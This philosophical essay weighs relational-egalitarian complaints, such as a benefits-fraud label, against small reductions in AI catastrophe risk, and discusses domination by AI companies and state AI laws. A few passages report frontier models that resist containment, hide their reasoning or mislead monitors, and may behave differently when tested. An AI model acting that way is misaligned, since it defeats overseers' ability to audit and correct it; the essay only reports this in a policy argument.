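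Voorhoeve explains when one claim is relevant to another by how much people may favour themselves over others. Nobody has to die to save a stranger, but it would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a sore throat. Curran (2022) turns this into a "Sacrifice Test" in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*. A claim to avoid a smaller harm is relevant to a claim to avoid a greater one only if a person could permissibly avoid the smaller harm by letting someone else suffer the greater.

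### Is a relational wrong relevant to a death?

Suppose a woman on her way to the benefits office sees a man drowning. If she stops to rescue him, she will miss her interview, and the office will label her a suspected fraud for a year before correcting the mistake. Most people would say she has to rescue him, although she could be furious with the office afterwards. If so, a claim not to be labelled as in Policy B is probably not relevant to a death. But if rescuing him would make her someone's slave for life, she could surely refuse, so a claim not to be enslaved is relevant. Many real cases fall between these, such as a family that spends years at the mercy of the tax authorities and loses its home.

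The risks people have taken to escape slavery support this judgement. Enslaved people in the American South ran away even though they might be whipped, sold or killed if they failed. In 1849 Henry Brown, a slave in Virginia, had himself nailed into a wooden crate and shipped to Philadelphia, a journey of about 27 hours that could easily have killed him. A man with 40 years left who accepts a one-in-ten risk of death to be free values his freedom at four years of life or more. However, these risks don't show how much people value standing alone. Brown escaped after his wife's owner had sold her and their children, and people who flee slavery are usually also fleeing violence and hard labour.

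The conclusion doesn't extend to slighter wrongs just because they also involve domination or stigma. The break-even figure for Policy B, 29 days of healthy life per claimant, is the same expected loss as a 1-in-500 chance of losing 40 years. Few people would run such a risk to remove a label that ends in a refund. Their reluctance is only rough evidence of how serious the wrong is, since most slaves never tried to escape and nobody would infer that slavery was a small wrong to them. But a relational egalitarian who thinks the label is relevant to death needs a reason other than the example of slavery.

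### Judging claims by each person's prospects

In the four steps, Voorhoeve assumes that we know who will suffer what. When we don't, we can judge claims ex ante, by people's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by what ends up happening to someone. Curran gives an example with five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the disease unless each gets a dose. Ex ante, Bernard has the strongest claim, because he faces near-certain death while each of the others faces a one-in-five risk. Ex post, the claims are equally strong, because one person dies whoever gets the medicine.

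Since the catastrophe would kill one person in eight, Policy A lowers each person's chance of being killed by

1/8 × 1/1,000,000 = 1.25 in 10 million

That is the same small gain in life expectancy as before, more exactly 2.6 minutes. Francis cites roughly one fatal injury per 10 million car trips in the United States, so Policy A benefits each person slightly more than sparing them one drive would.

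Now suppose that the label is as bad as losing two weeks of healthy life, about half the break-even figure. Two weeks is more than 7,000 times as long as 2.6 minutes, so each claimant for Policy B has a far stronger ex ante complaint than anyone has for Policy A. The small claims also seem irrelevant. If a person could save a stranger from losing two weeks of healthy life by driving across town, the risk of a crash would be a poor excuse for staying at home. On the ex ante reading, then, the government should fund Policy B, although Policy A would save twice as many life-years.

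This result depends on how bad the label is. If it were only as bad for each claimant as losing an hour, a loss of 2.6 minutes would no longer be negligible in comparison. The 8 billion small claims would then be relevant, and together they would easily favour Policy A. If the label did not reduce the claimants' well-being at all, they would have no complaint, because Curran measures complaints only by their effect on well-being. Relational egalitarians therefore have to show that the wrong is serious before they can use this reasoning. It would also support, equally well, a policy that spared 500,000 people two weeks of flu.

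*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes an example that the philosopher Johann Frick has used to defend the ex ante reading. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If we were choosing for one child, we would pick the riskier vaccine. Frick thinks we should also pick it for the million, although about 1,000 will die, because we can tell each child that we did what was in their best interest.

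That is a good argument when one option is best for everyone, but here claimants may well prefer to lose the label, while everyone else does better under Policy A. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, recommends the ex ante approach for cases where people's claims don't conflict, which would exclude this one.

### Judging claims by what the catastrophe would do

If the catastrophe happened, a billion people would each have lost 40 years, and next to that a two-week loss looks trivial. But Policy A will almost certainly make no difference to whether anyone dies, so someone who judges claims ex post has to decide how to discount for this. Curran discounts each victim's claim separately:

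40 years × 1/1,000,000 = about 21 minutes

This is eight times the ex ante figure, because it applies only to the people who would die, but it is still tiny compared with two weeks.

Curran's own case is similar, though with more at stake on the other side. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that would lower a country's risk of a fatal AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation. Ex ante, each patient's claim is much stronger than any citizen's. Ex post, a catastrophe would kill all 100 million people but almost certainly won't happen, so no possible outcome has 50 deaths. The philanthropist therefore can't tell the patients that he expects other people to die if he treats them. Curran concludes that both readings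 favour the patients. If each citizen faced a separate risk, the research would probably prevent about 50 deaths, and Curran thinks the ex post reading could then support it.

Officials could instead decide which claims are relevant before discounting any of them for probability. Death would then count at its full 40 years, and the two-week label would not count at all. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, rejects this procedure using an example from air travel. Suppose a new flight path would save a great many passengers time but create a minute risk that a plane will fall on an island's only inhabitant. If we compare delay with death before considering the probability, we can never allow the flights. Applied to AI, the procedure would prioritize even a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the chance of catastrophe over removing any number of two-week labels.

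Francis thinks the mistake is to treat small risks of death as irrelevant in the first place. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose we can save either one named man or 800 people whom a lottery will pick from 8 million New Yorkers. We should save the 800, so the New Yorkers' claims must be relevant, although each faces only a one-in-10,000 risk.
2. Whether one person's claim is relevant can't depend on how many other people share the danger, or on whether they would all die together.
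3. So the New Yorkers' claims are still relevant if there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all 8 million will die and otherwise nobody will.

Curran would presumably reject step 2, because she thinks it matters whether we can expect to save anyone. But step 2 is hard to give up, since it would be strange to tell a New Yorker that her claim counts for less because, if she dies, her neighbours will die too.

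Francis therefore proposes that a risk of death should add to the total only in proportion to its probability, but should remain relevant however small it is. Under this proposal, a tiny risk also can't make other people's lesser claims irrelevant. All the claims on both sides of the choice between Policy A and Policy B then count, and the break-even figure is again 29 days. The table shows how much the result depends on the method if each claimant loses two weeks because of the label.

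| How officials judge the claims | Each person's claim to Policy A | Policy they should fund |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all expected losses | 2.6 minutes | A |
| Ex ante, ignoring tiny claims | 2.6 minutes | B |
| Ex post, discounting first (Curran) | 21 minutes | B |
| Ex post, testing relevance first | 40 years | A |
| Small risks of death always relevant (Francis) | 2.6 minutes | A |

If the label were worse than losing 29 days, Policy B would also have the better total, and most of these disagreements would not affect the choice. They matter more when Policy A is more effective. If Policy A lowered the risk by one in 10,000, it would have the better total unless the label were as bad as losing eight years. Each person's ex ante gain would still be only about four and a half hours, so someone with a much less serious complaint could object to Policy A.

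### Choosing between causes

Rethink Priorities uses contractualism to argue that donors should generally fund malaria nets over work on preventing human extinction. In one of its examples, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and we can remove either her risk or all of theirs. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation and helping Amy only half of one, but Rethink Priorities thinks Amy probably has the stronger claim to help. Malaria nets similarly reduce some people's risk of death by much more than work on preventing extinction reduces anyone's.

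This doesn't mean that victims of injustice come first. Rethink Priorities imagines that Bill has maliciously thrown a rock through Ann's window and can either repair it or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death. Bill owes Ann a new window, but he should save Carl. Because a broken window is a minor injustice, Rethink Priorities also considers reparations for American slavery. It doubts that any living person's claim to reparations is clearly stronger than a child's claim to be saved from dying of malaria. Someone who rejects Policy A because it does so little for each person may therefore have to spend the money on fighting malaria before helping the claimants.

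A reader of the essay replied that contractualism might not support malaria nets either. If curing one woman of a fatal disease cost $1 billion, Americans could pay for it with about $3 each, roughly the price of a net. Spending that money on nets would save far more lives, but a contractualist who compares claims one by one seems to have to choose the woman, because each net gives its owner only a small chance of avoiding death. Bob Fischer, who co-wrote the essay, called this type of problem bad but not a dealbreaker. He uses contractualism as one theory among several, which seems like the right weight to give it here.

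### Policies that are certain to kill or brand someone

Rüger objects to the ex ante reading with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the people inside. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we must save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in which box. Each hostage then has only a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box, and on Rüger's numbers each has better prospects if the villain shoots at that box. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let him shoot at it, although someone will certainly die. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should change what we ought to do.

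Something similar could happen with a fraud system. Suppose 10 million people claim benefits and a new system will label 500,000 of them at random. If being labelled is as bad as losing two weeks of healthy life, each claimant's expected loss is 0.7 days. If the system saves enough money to raise everyone's benefits by an amount worth one day of healthy life, each claimant has better prospects with it. On the ex ante reading, nobody can then complain about the system, even though it is certain to label half a million people. The claimants in Policy B do well on this reading only because the agency has already labelled them.

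A relational egalitarian could answer that all 10 million people have a complaint from the start, because the agency has unchecked power over each of them. Real systems also rarely pick people at random, and those more likely to be picked would have a stronger complaint. Both answers are reasonable, but they hold only if the power and the discrimination are serious wrongs in themselves.

### Horton's argument about repeated risks

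Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that limited aggregation fails when people take small risks repeatedly. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, presents the argument using "a zillion" for some enormous number. It is fine to cure someone's headache at a one-in-a-zillion risk of another person's death, since we take such risks whenever we drive to buy aspirin. Suppose a corridor has a zillion buttons, each of which cures one headache and gives someone else a ticket in a zillion-ticket lottery whose winner will die. Pressing any one button seems as acceptable as the drive. But pressing them all cures a zillion headaches and causes one certain death, which limited aggregation forbids. Dougherty (2013) made a similar argument earlier in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*.

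Governments face choices like this repeatedly. Suppose ministers choose between a Policy A and a Policy B 1,000 times, with different claimants each time, and that the reductions in risk add up. If they always choose Policy B, they spare 500 million people the two-week label. They also give up a one-in-a-thousand reduction in the chance of catastrophe, which amounts to a million expected deaths, or nearly two days of life for everyone alive. Two days is a large enough fraction of two weeks to make the claims against catastrophe relevant to the whole series of choices, and those claims total about twice as much as the claims against the label. Limited aggregation, judged ex ante, therefore favours Policy B in each choice but Policy A for the series.

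Wu replies that a series of permissible choices need not be permissible as a whole, and that even without risk, limited aggregation conflicts with the assumption that it must be. Other ordinary moral beliefs conflict with similar assumptions. For example, it seems that a person in great pain must bear one more second of it to spare a hundred people an hour of the same pain, but that no one has to bear decades of pain made up of such seconds. This reply may well save limited aggregation from contradiction, but it is less help to a finance minister, who can see many of the choices coming and could decide on the whole programme at once. The claimants' objection to a whole programme succeeds only if the label is a good deal worse than the small losses that have built up for everybody else.

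### What if the catastrophe is likely?

Each person's claim to protection might not be tiny if an AI catastrophe is likely in their lifetime. Rethink Priorities concedes that contractualists should prefer reducing the risk of extinction to fighting poverty if that risk is high enough and a donor can reduce it enough. It doubts that most people hold views that would justify this, since experts disagree widely and donors commonly assume they might reduce the risk by only one in 10,000.

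Curran replies to a similar objection that the size of the existing risk is mostly beside the point, because what gives a person a claim is how much a policy reduces it. That is right, but nobody can take a whole percentage point off a risk of 0.08%, whereas it might be possible with a risk of 5%. If Policy A lowered the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point, each person's gain would be

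1/8 × 1/100 × 40 years = 0.05 years, or about 18 days

Everyone alive would then have a stronger ex ante complaint than a claimant with a two-week label. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median forecast of the risk for 2050 was four percentage points lower with slow AI progress than with rapid progress. If slowing AI down would lower the risk by that much, it would be worth about 73 days to each person. No single ministry is likely to achieve that, and the forecasts don't show that a deliberate slowdown would have this effect. But if a slowdown did, people with slight or moderate relational complaints could no longer object that it did too little for anyone else, though someone facing slavery still could.

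## Do relational egalitarians have their own reason to prevent an AI catastrophe?

A government that compares what each person stands to gain may decide that Policy A does too little for any one person. This comparison treats an AI catastrophe like a disease, but a catastrophe would probably result from a company's decision to build or release a dangerous system, and the people at risk can object that nobody asked them. If exposing people to a risk they can't control is a form of domination, relational egalitarians have a reason to restrain AI companies that doesn't depend on adding up tiny chances of death.

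Philosophers have mostly worked out this view for cars, workplaces and guns, so extending it to AI catastrophe takes some inference.

### When is imposing a risk domination?

In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of driverless cars that Waymo, Google's self-driving business, was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit the O'Polka family's 10-year-old son. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. The cars never injured the O'Polkas, so if Waymo wronged them, it did so by exposing them to the risk of injury. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that this exposure was a kind of domination.

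Maheshwari and Nyholm look for three things, which are a difference in power, dependency and arbitrariness. Waymo could put the O'Polkas in danger, and the O'Polkas had no comparable power over Waymo. They also depended on the company for their safety. A swimmer depends on her coach too, but she can easily find another, whereas a family can avoid cars on its street only by moving house or staying indoors. Maheshwari and Nyholm follow Pettit in calling power arbitrary when the people subject to it do not control it, so that its holder can use it without independent justification or significant penalty. Companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona because Arizona's rules were looser, and no law required them to consult residents.

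Domination is a matter of degree, and it doesn't strictly require a difference in power. Maheshwari and Nyholm think that two drunk drivers who endanger each other can each dominate the other.

In another of Maheshwari and Nyholm's cases, a cleaner at Citigroup learned only afterwards that her shift might have exposed her to the coronavirus. She wasn't infected, but she asked, "So who guarantees my safety?" Maheshwari and Nyholm doubt that money alone can put such a wrong right, because her employers could pay her and do the same thing the following week. They would rather give people like her a part in deciding which risks they run.

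### Robotaxis that make people safer

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua 2026) reports the company's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By those figures, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, and in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, found a smaller advantage. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, the metropolitan area that includes Chandler, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco.

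A lower crash rate per mile makes residents safer only if robotaxis replace human drivers and don't just add traffic. At the institute's overall rates, total crashes fall as long as robotaxis drive fewer than about 3.2 miles for every human mile they replace:

4.06 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 3.2

In San Francisco the limit would be about 1.5 miles. Robotaxis probably stay well within both limits, so residents are probably safer with them.

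Maheshwari and Nyholm define imposing a risk as creating or raising the likelihood that something bad will happen to someone. If robotaxis lower a resident's overall risk, it is doubtful that Waymo imposes a risk on her. She can still complain that a company decided for her how safe her street would be and could have decided otherwise. The slave with the kindly master could make the same complaint, even though he was doing well.

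Maheshwari and Nyholm think that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. That seems too strong when the benefits include other residents' lives. If Chandler banned the cars and human drivers then killed more people, those victims would have had no more say than the O'Polkas did. A better response to the complaint would be to keep the cars and give the public some control over the company.

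California has done this to some extent. On 11 November 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had driven into a construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It must show the department that its cars can handle such situations before they return to freeways. A Californian in 2026 has a much weaker complaint than the O'Polkas had in 2018, mainly because the department has the power to stop the cars, not because of the 82%.

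### Companies that build frontier AI

The companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", AI models fit the first two conditions better than Waymo does. Hardly anyone could expose them to a comparable danger in return, and no one can escape a catastrophe by moving to another town or refusing to use chatbots.

Whether AI companies' power is arbitrary depends on what would make them stop. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe anyone can safely release the strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also fear executives will put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that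 it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff. But even if both companies are sincere, their replies describe what they themselves have decided to do, and they could decide differently next year. The public then depends on their goodwill, which for Pettit is never enough to make anyone free. Executives might answer that they have little choice, because a rival would build the same model anyway. Competition may explain why one company's restraint achieves little, but each company still chooses whether to add to the risk.

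In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares AI developers with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers first. When Häggström was writing, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few if any of the 8 billion people who might be at risk. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 without a catastrophe, but people can still complain that they weren't asked, just as someone could complain if he was made to play Russian roulette in his sleep and survived.

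How much risk would be tolerable? If a release had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 deaths,

eight times the number that Policy A averts. Häggström takes this figure seriously but won't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes. He also discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson's own figure is 2%, partly because he hopes that AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be

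0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49, or just under half.

He also doesn't think that each person must consent. If everyone had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and if people have no veto, they can't opt out, so calling the arrangement informed consent is misleading. He wants collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* puts the complaint more strongly. It calls the companies' conduct "a form of tyranny" and predicts that the public would probably vote to end the project. Its evidence includes a Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. People can be concerned about a technology without wanting to abolish it, so the survey doesn't show how they would vote. But the complaint is that nobody has asked them, and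 that doesn't depend on how they would vote.

The argument faces a difficulty if the danger is not real. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely and went ahead without being sure. We now know that it was impossible, so they never had the power to end life on Earth, however reckless they may have been. If sceptics about AI doom are right, today's AI companies lack that power too.

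Laborde's *Being Free, Feeling Free* (2024) suggests a way to deal with this. She discusses black men who meet a police patrol and women who run in a London park at night. Whether anyone there could attack them and get away with it depends on who is around and what those people would condone. She argues that people in such cases are unfree to the extent that their evidence justifies them in believing they are. If this reasoning extends to AI, the public can complain about a risk that is reasonable to fear on present evidence, even if later research shows that nothing could have happened. AI companies hold much of that evidence, which is a good reason to make them publish it.

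### What can outsiders check?

American states have begun to require this. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that SB 53 makes frontier developers publish a safety framework and, before each release, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that the law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

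New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it gives a new state office the power to make rules for developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which describes the law before its final amendment, reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and no right for private individuals to sue. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

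These laws make it harder for a company to act with impunity, because it has to explain itself and can be caught lying. They limit its power to act at will less, since a company that honestly reports a danger can generally still go ahead. The reports also rely heavily on the company's own tests. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a sufficiently capable model might behave differently when it detects a test. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a misleading version of it. Auditors could check whether a company ran the tests it described, but they may not be able to tell whether the model was deceiving both them and the company.

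The federal government can do more. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that sets up a voluntary framework for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. So federal officials can stop a company, as California stopped Waymo. But *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, a November report in The Information, suggests that the public can't find out how they decide. A republican would see officials who can stop a company at will as a second unchecked power, though perhaps a useful one.

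Even an ideal American system would leave out most of the people at risk, because about 96% of them live in other countries and can't vote for the officials who would make these decisions. They are in roughly the same position as Chandler's residents were, but without the option of moving to California.

California's regulators could also learn from mistakes. They restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and when the corrections failed, they acted again in November. Nobody can regulate extinction this way, because a check on catastrophic risk has to work before the first serious failure. The power to refuse a release therefore matters much more than the power to impose a fine afterwards.

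### Does everyone dominate everyone?

If imposing a risk without permission is domination, ordinary life seems to be full of domination. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park might hit a stranger, and every driver endangers everyone else on the road. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is a reason against these activities, but that their benefits usually outweigh it. On this view, driving is permissible, but nearly everything anyone does still involves a minor wrong.

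Relational egalitarians can give a better answer in the case of driving. Drivers can kill one another, but they are all subject to the same traffic laws and penalties, so none of them stands above the rest. Two drunk drivers may each restrict the other's freedom, but neither is the other's inferior. Laborde's account supports a similar distinction. She thinks a person dominates others when laws and social norms reliably back their power to interfere, as they backed slave owners. A mugger who gets lucky in a well-policed city doesn't dominate its residents, because the law is against him. She sets aside domination by companies, but an AI developer's power seems closer to the slave owner's in this respect, since it rests on property, contracts and public permission rather than luck.

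The same problem arises for people who believe in a right against risk. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) discusses a man making toast, who has perhaps a one in billions chance of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. If the neighbour had a right against every risk, however small, making toast would infringe it. People might instead have a right only against risks above some threshold, such as one in 500,000. But then a man could choose one of 100,000 revolvers at random, knowing that one of them holds a single bullet, and fire it at his sleeping neighbour. With six chambers in each gun, the chance of killing her is one in 600,000, so he would infringe no right.

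A threshold also lets people avoid infringing rights by spreading a risk more widely. Suppose a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the threshold lies between these figures, only dumping it in the pond infringes anyone's right. Yet if the risks are independent, dumping it in the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody. Similarly, a company that took a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would infringe nobody's right under a threshold of one in 500,000.

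Smith solves this with the idea of abnormality that he also uses to defend lexical priority. A fatal fire started by a toaster would need a special explanation, but a death from the revolver would not, however many revolvers there were. Smith proposes that we have a right against actions that could harm us without anything abnormal happening, so spreading a danger across many people doesn't make it more acceptable. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to fall ill, it would be normal for some particular person to fall ill, and that person has a complaint.

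For AI, this lets us ask whether a catastrophe would need a special explanation, rather than argue about its exact probability. If a company released a system it knew it couldn't control, and the system killed people, few would wonder how it happened. If the company had good reason to think the model was controllable and several independent safeguards failed together, people would want to know what went wrong. On the evidence in Mills's article, releasing some of the strongest internal models might be more like firing the revolver. Most models already on sale are probably more like the toaster, at least in their risk of mass death. Experts will disagree about many cases in between, but they can investigate what a company knows about its own system more easily than they can tell a 0.08% risk from a 2% risk.

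### Gambles that people vote for

The complaint about domination concerns who controls a risk, so it may not apply to a risk that people control together. Laborde notes that interference by democratically authorised powers need not dominate anyone, because suitable checks restrain the people who hold those powers. Suppose the whole world held a fair and well-informed referendum, and 60% voted to accept Aaronson's 2% chance of extinction. The expected toll would be 160 million deaths, but most of the complaint about domination would no longer apply.

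Some of the republican objection might remain even if a majority voted for the gamble. Children would have had no vote, and republicans usually want minorities to be able to contest a majority's decision, especially when their lives are at stake. But meeting every such demand would not make the gamble less deadly. Anyone who thinks voters still shouldn't take it needs another reason, such as the number of people who would die or each person's claim not to be killed.

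Some catastrophes involve no domination because nobody imposes them. Laborde, like other republicans, holds that only human power dominates, not natural or impersonal forces. An asteroid could therefore kill everyone without dominating anybody. In most AI catastrophes, however, someone would have imposed the risk. If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, the terrorist would impose the risk, and so perhaps would a company that carelessly made this possible. If an AI system escaped human control, people could complain about those who had built it without permission. It would be harder to blame anyone if the system escaped despite every precaution that an informed public had asked for.

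A government concerned only with preventing domination would therefore work harder to prevent an AI catastrophe than to prevent an equally likely asteroid strike that would kill the same number of people. Giving AI some priority is defensible, since states have a particular duty to restrain people who endanger others. But ignoring the asteroid would be absurd, and I know of no relational egalitarian who suggests it.

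### If nobody is left

If the only duty were to reduce the number of unequal relationships, extinction would fulfil it. But the complaint about risk doesn't depend on how many such relationships are left. A company wrongs people when it gambles with their lives, while they are still alive to object. If they then die as a result, their deaths don't cancel the wrong, just as a murderer is still to blame although his victim can no longer complain.

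On this view, though, the company has wronged people just as it would have if the gamble had succeeded. Extinction is so much worse than a lucky escape because everybody dies, and the complaint about control doesn't account for that difference. Relational egalitarians who think equal relationships are part of a good life can add that extinction ends all those relationships too. But that is one more loss people suffer by dying, and a welfarist can also count it.

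A catastrophe that killed a billion people would leave about 7 billion survivors, and their relations might get much worse. Governments could keep emergency powers for decades, and people who controlled food or medicine might have others at their mercy. If so, anyone who cares about equality among the survivors has a reason to prevent the catastrophe. But nobody can predict how the survivors would live, and some disasters have brought people together, at least for a while.

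### Security and other rights

The philosopher Henry Shue gave a different reason to put survival first. In *Basic Rights* (1980), he argued that some rights are basic because nobody can enjoy any other right without them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a right to something.
2. Nobody can enjoy that thing as a right without physical security, whatever the thing is.
3. So everyone also has a right to physical security.

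People don't really have a right to hold meetings if thugs can beat up anyone who attends. Shue held that when rights conflict, people may have to give up a non-basic right to secure a basic one, but not the reverse. This seems to support Policy A, because a woman must be alive before officials can listen to her or treat her as an equal.

Shue's argument is a strong objection to giving relational claims lexical priority over lives, since a rule that let everyone die to prevent a single insult would destroy the standing it was meant to protect. But it does much less to settle the choice between the two policies. Shue asked for social guarantees against standard threats, which are serious but ordinary and remediable, rather than the removal of every danger. Thugs who stop people from meeting in a hall are a threat of this kind. A one-in-a-million change in the chance of a catastrophe doesn't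 stop anyone from voting, marrying or appealing against a fraud label. If the risk were high enough that people gave up planning for the future, his argument would apply much more directly.

Shue also counted subsistence and some liberties as basic rights, alongside security. One of those liberties is effective participation in the decisions that determine whether people get security and subsistence. A benevolent dictator might keep everyone safe, but his subjects would not have safety as a right, because they would have no way to protest if he changed his mind. This point closely resembles the republican complaint about AI companies. It also supports the claimants in Policy B, who may need the agency's money for food and have no real way to appeal. So on Shue's argument there are basic claims on both sides of the choice, and preventing mass death regains priority only when the threat is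 large or the rival claim is fairly minor.

### Two ways to carry out Policy A

The original example doesn't specify how Policy A lowers the risk. Suppose the government could fund either research that helps companies control their models or a public regulator that can inspect models and stop companies from training or releasing them. Each would lower the risk by one in a million and so avert 1,000 expected deaths. A relational egalitarian has a reason to prefer the regulator, provided that courts and voters can hold it to account, because it would reduce the companies' unchecked power as well as the danger. The research would make everyone slightly safer but leave them just as dependent on the companies' goodwill.

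Like Policy B, the regulator would also give people some control over an organisation that can do them serious harm. It would protect far more people than the 500,000 claimants, but that doesn't necessarily make it better on relational grounds alone. The benefits agency has already branded each claimant and controls part of her income, while one country's regulator would give each of 8 billion people only a slight and indirect check on a few companies, and most of them would have no vote. If small claims to life don't automatically add up to outweigh a large relational claim, neither do small claims to control.

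The conflict between the two policies is therefore narrower than it looked, but a relational egalitarian still has no way to say how much each expected death should count. Suppose one company's next model has a 1% chance of killing everyone, another's has a one-in-a-million chance, and neither company answers to anybody. On the domination account, the two companies have much the same unchecked power over everyone else, and people have much the same complaint against both. But a regulator with time to inspect only one of the models should obviously choose the first, because its expected death toll is 80 million and the other's is 8,000.
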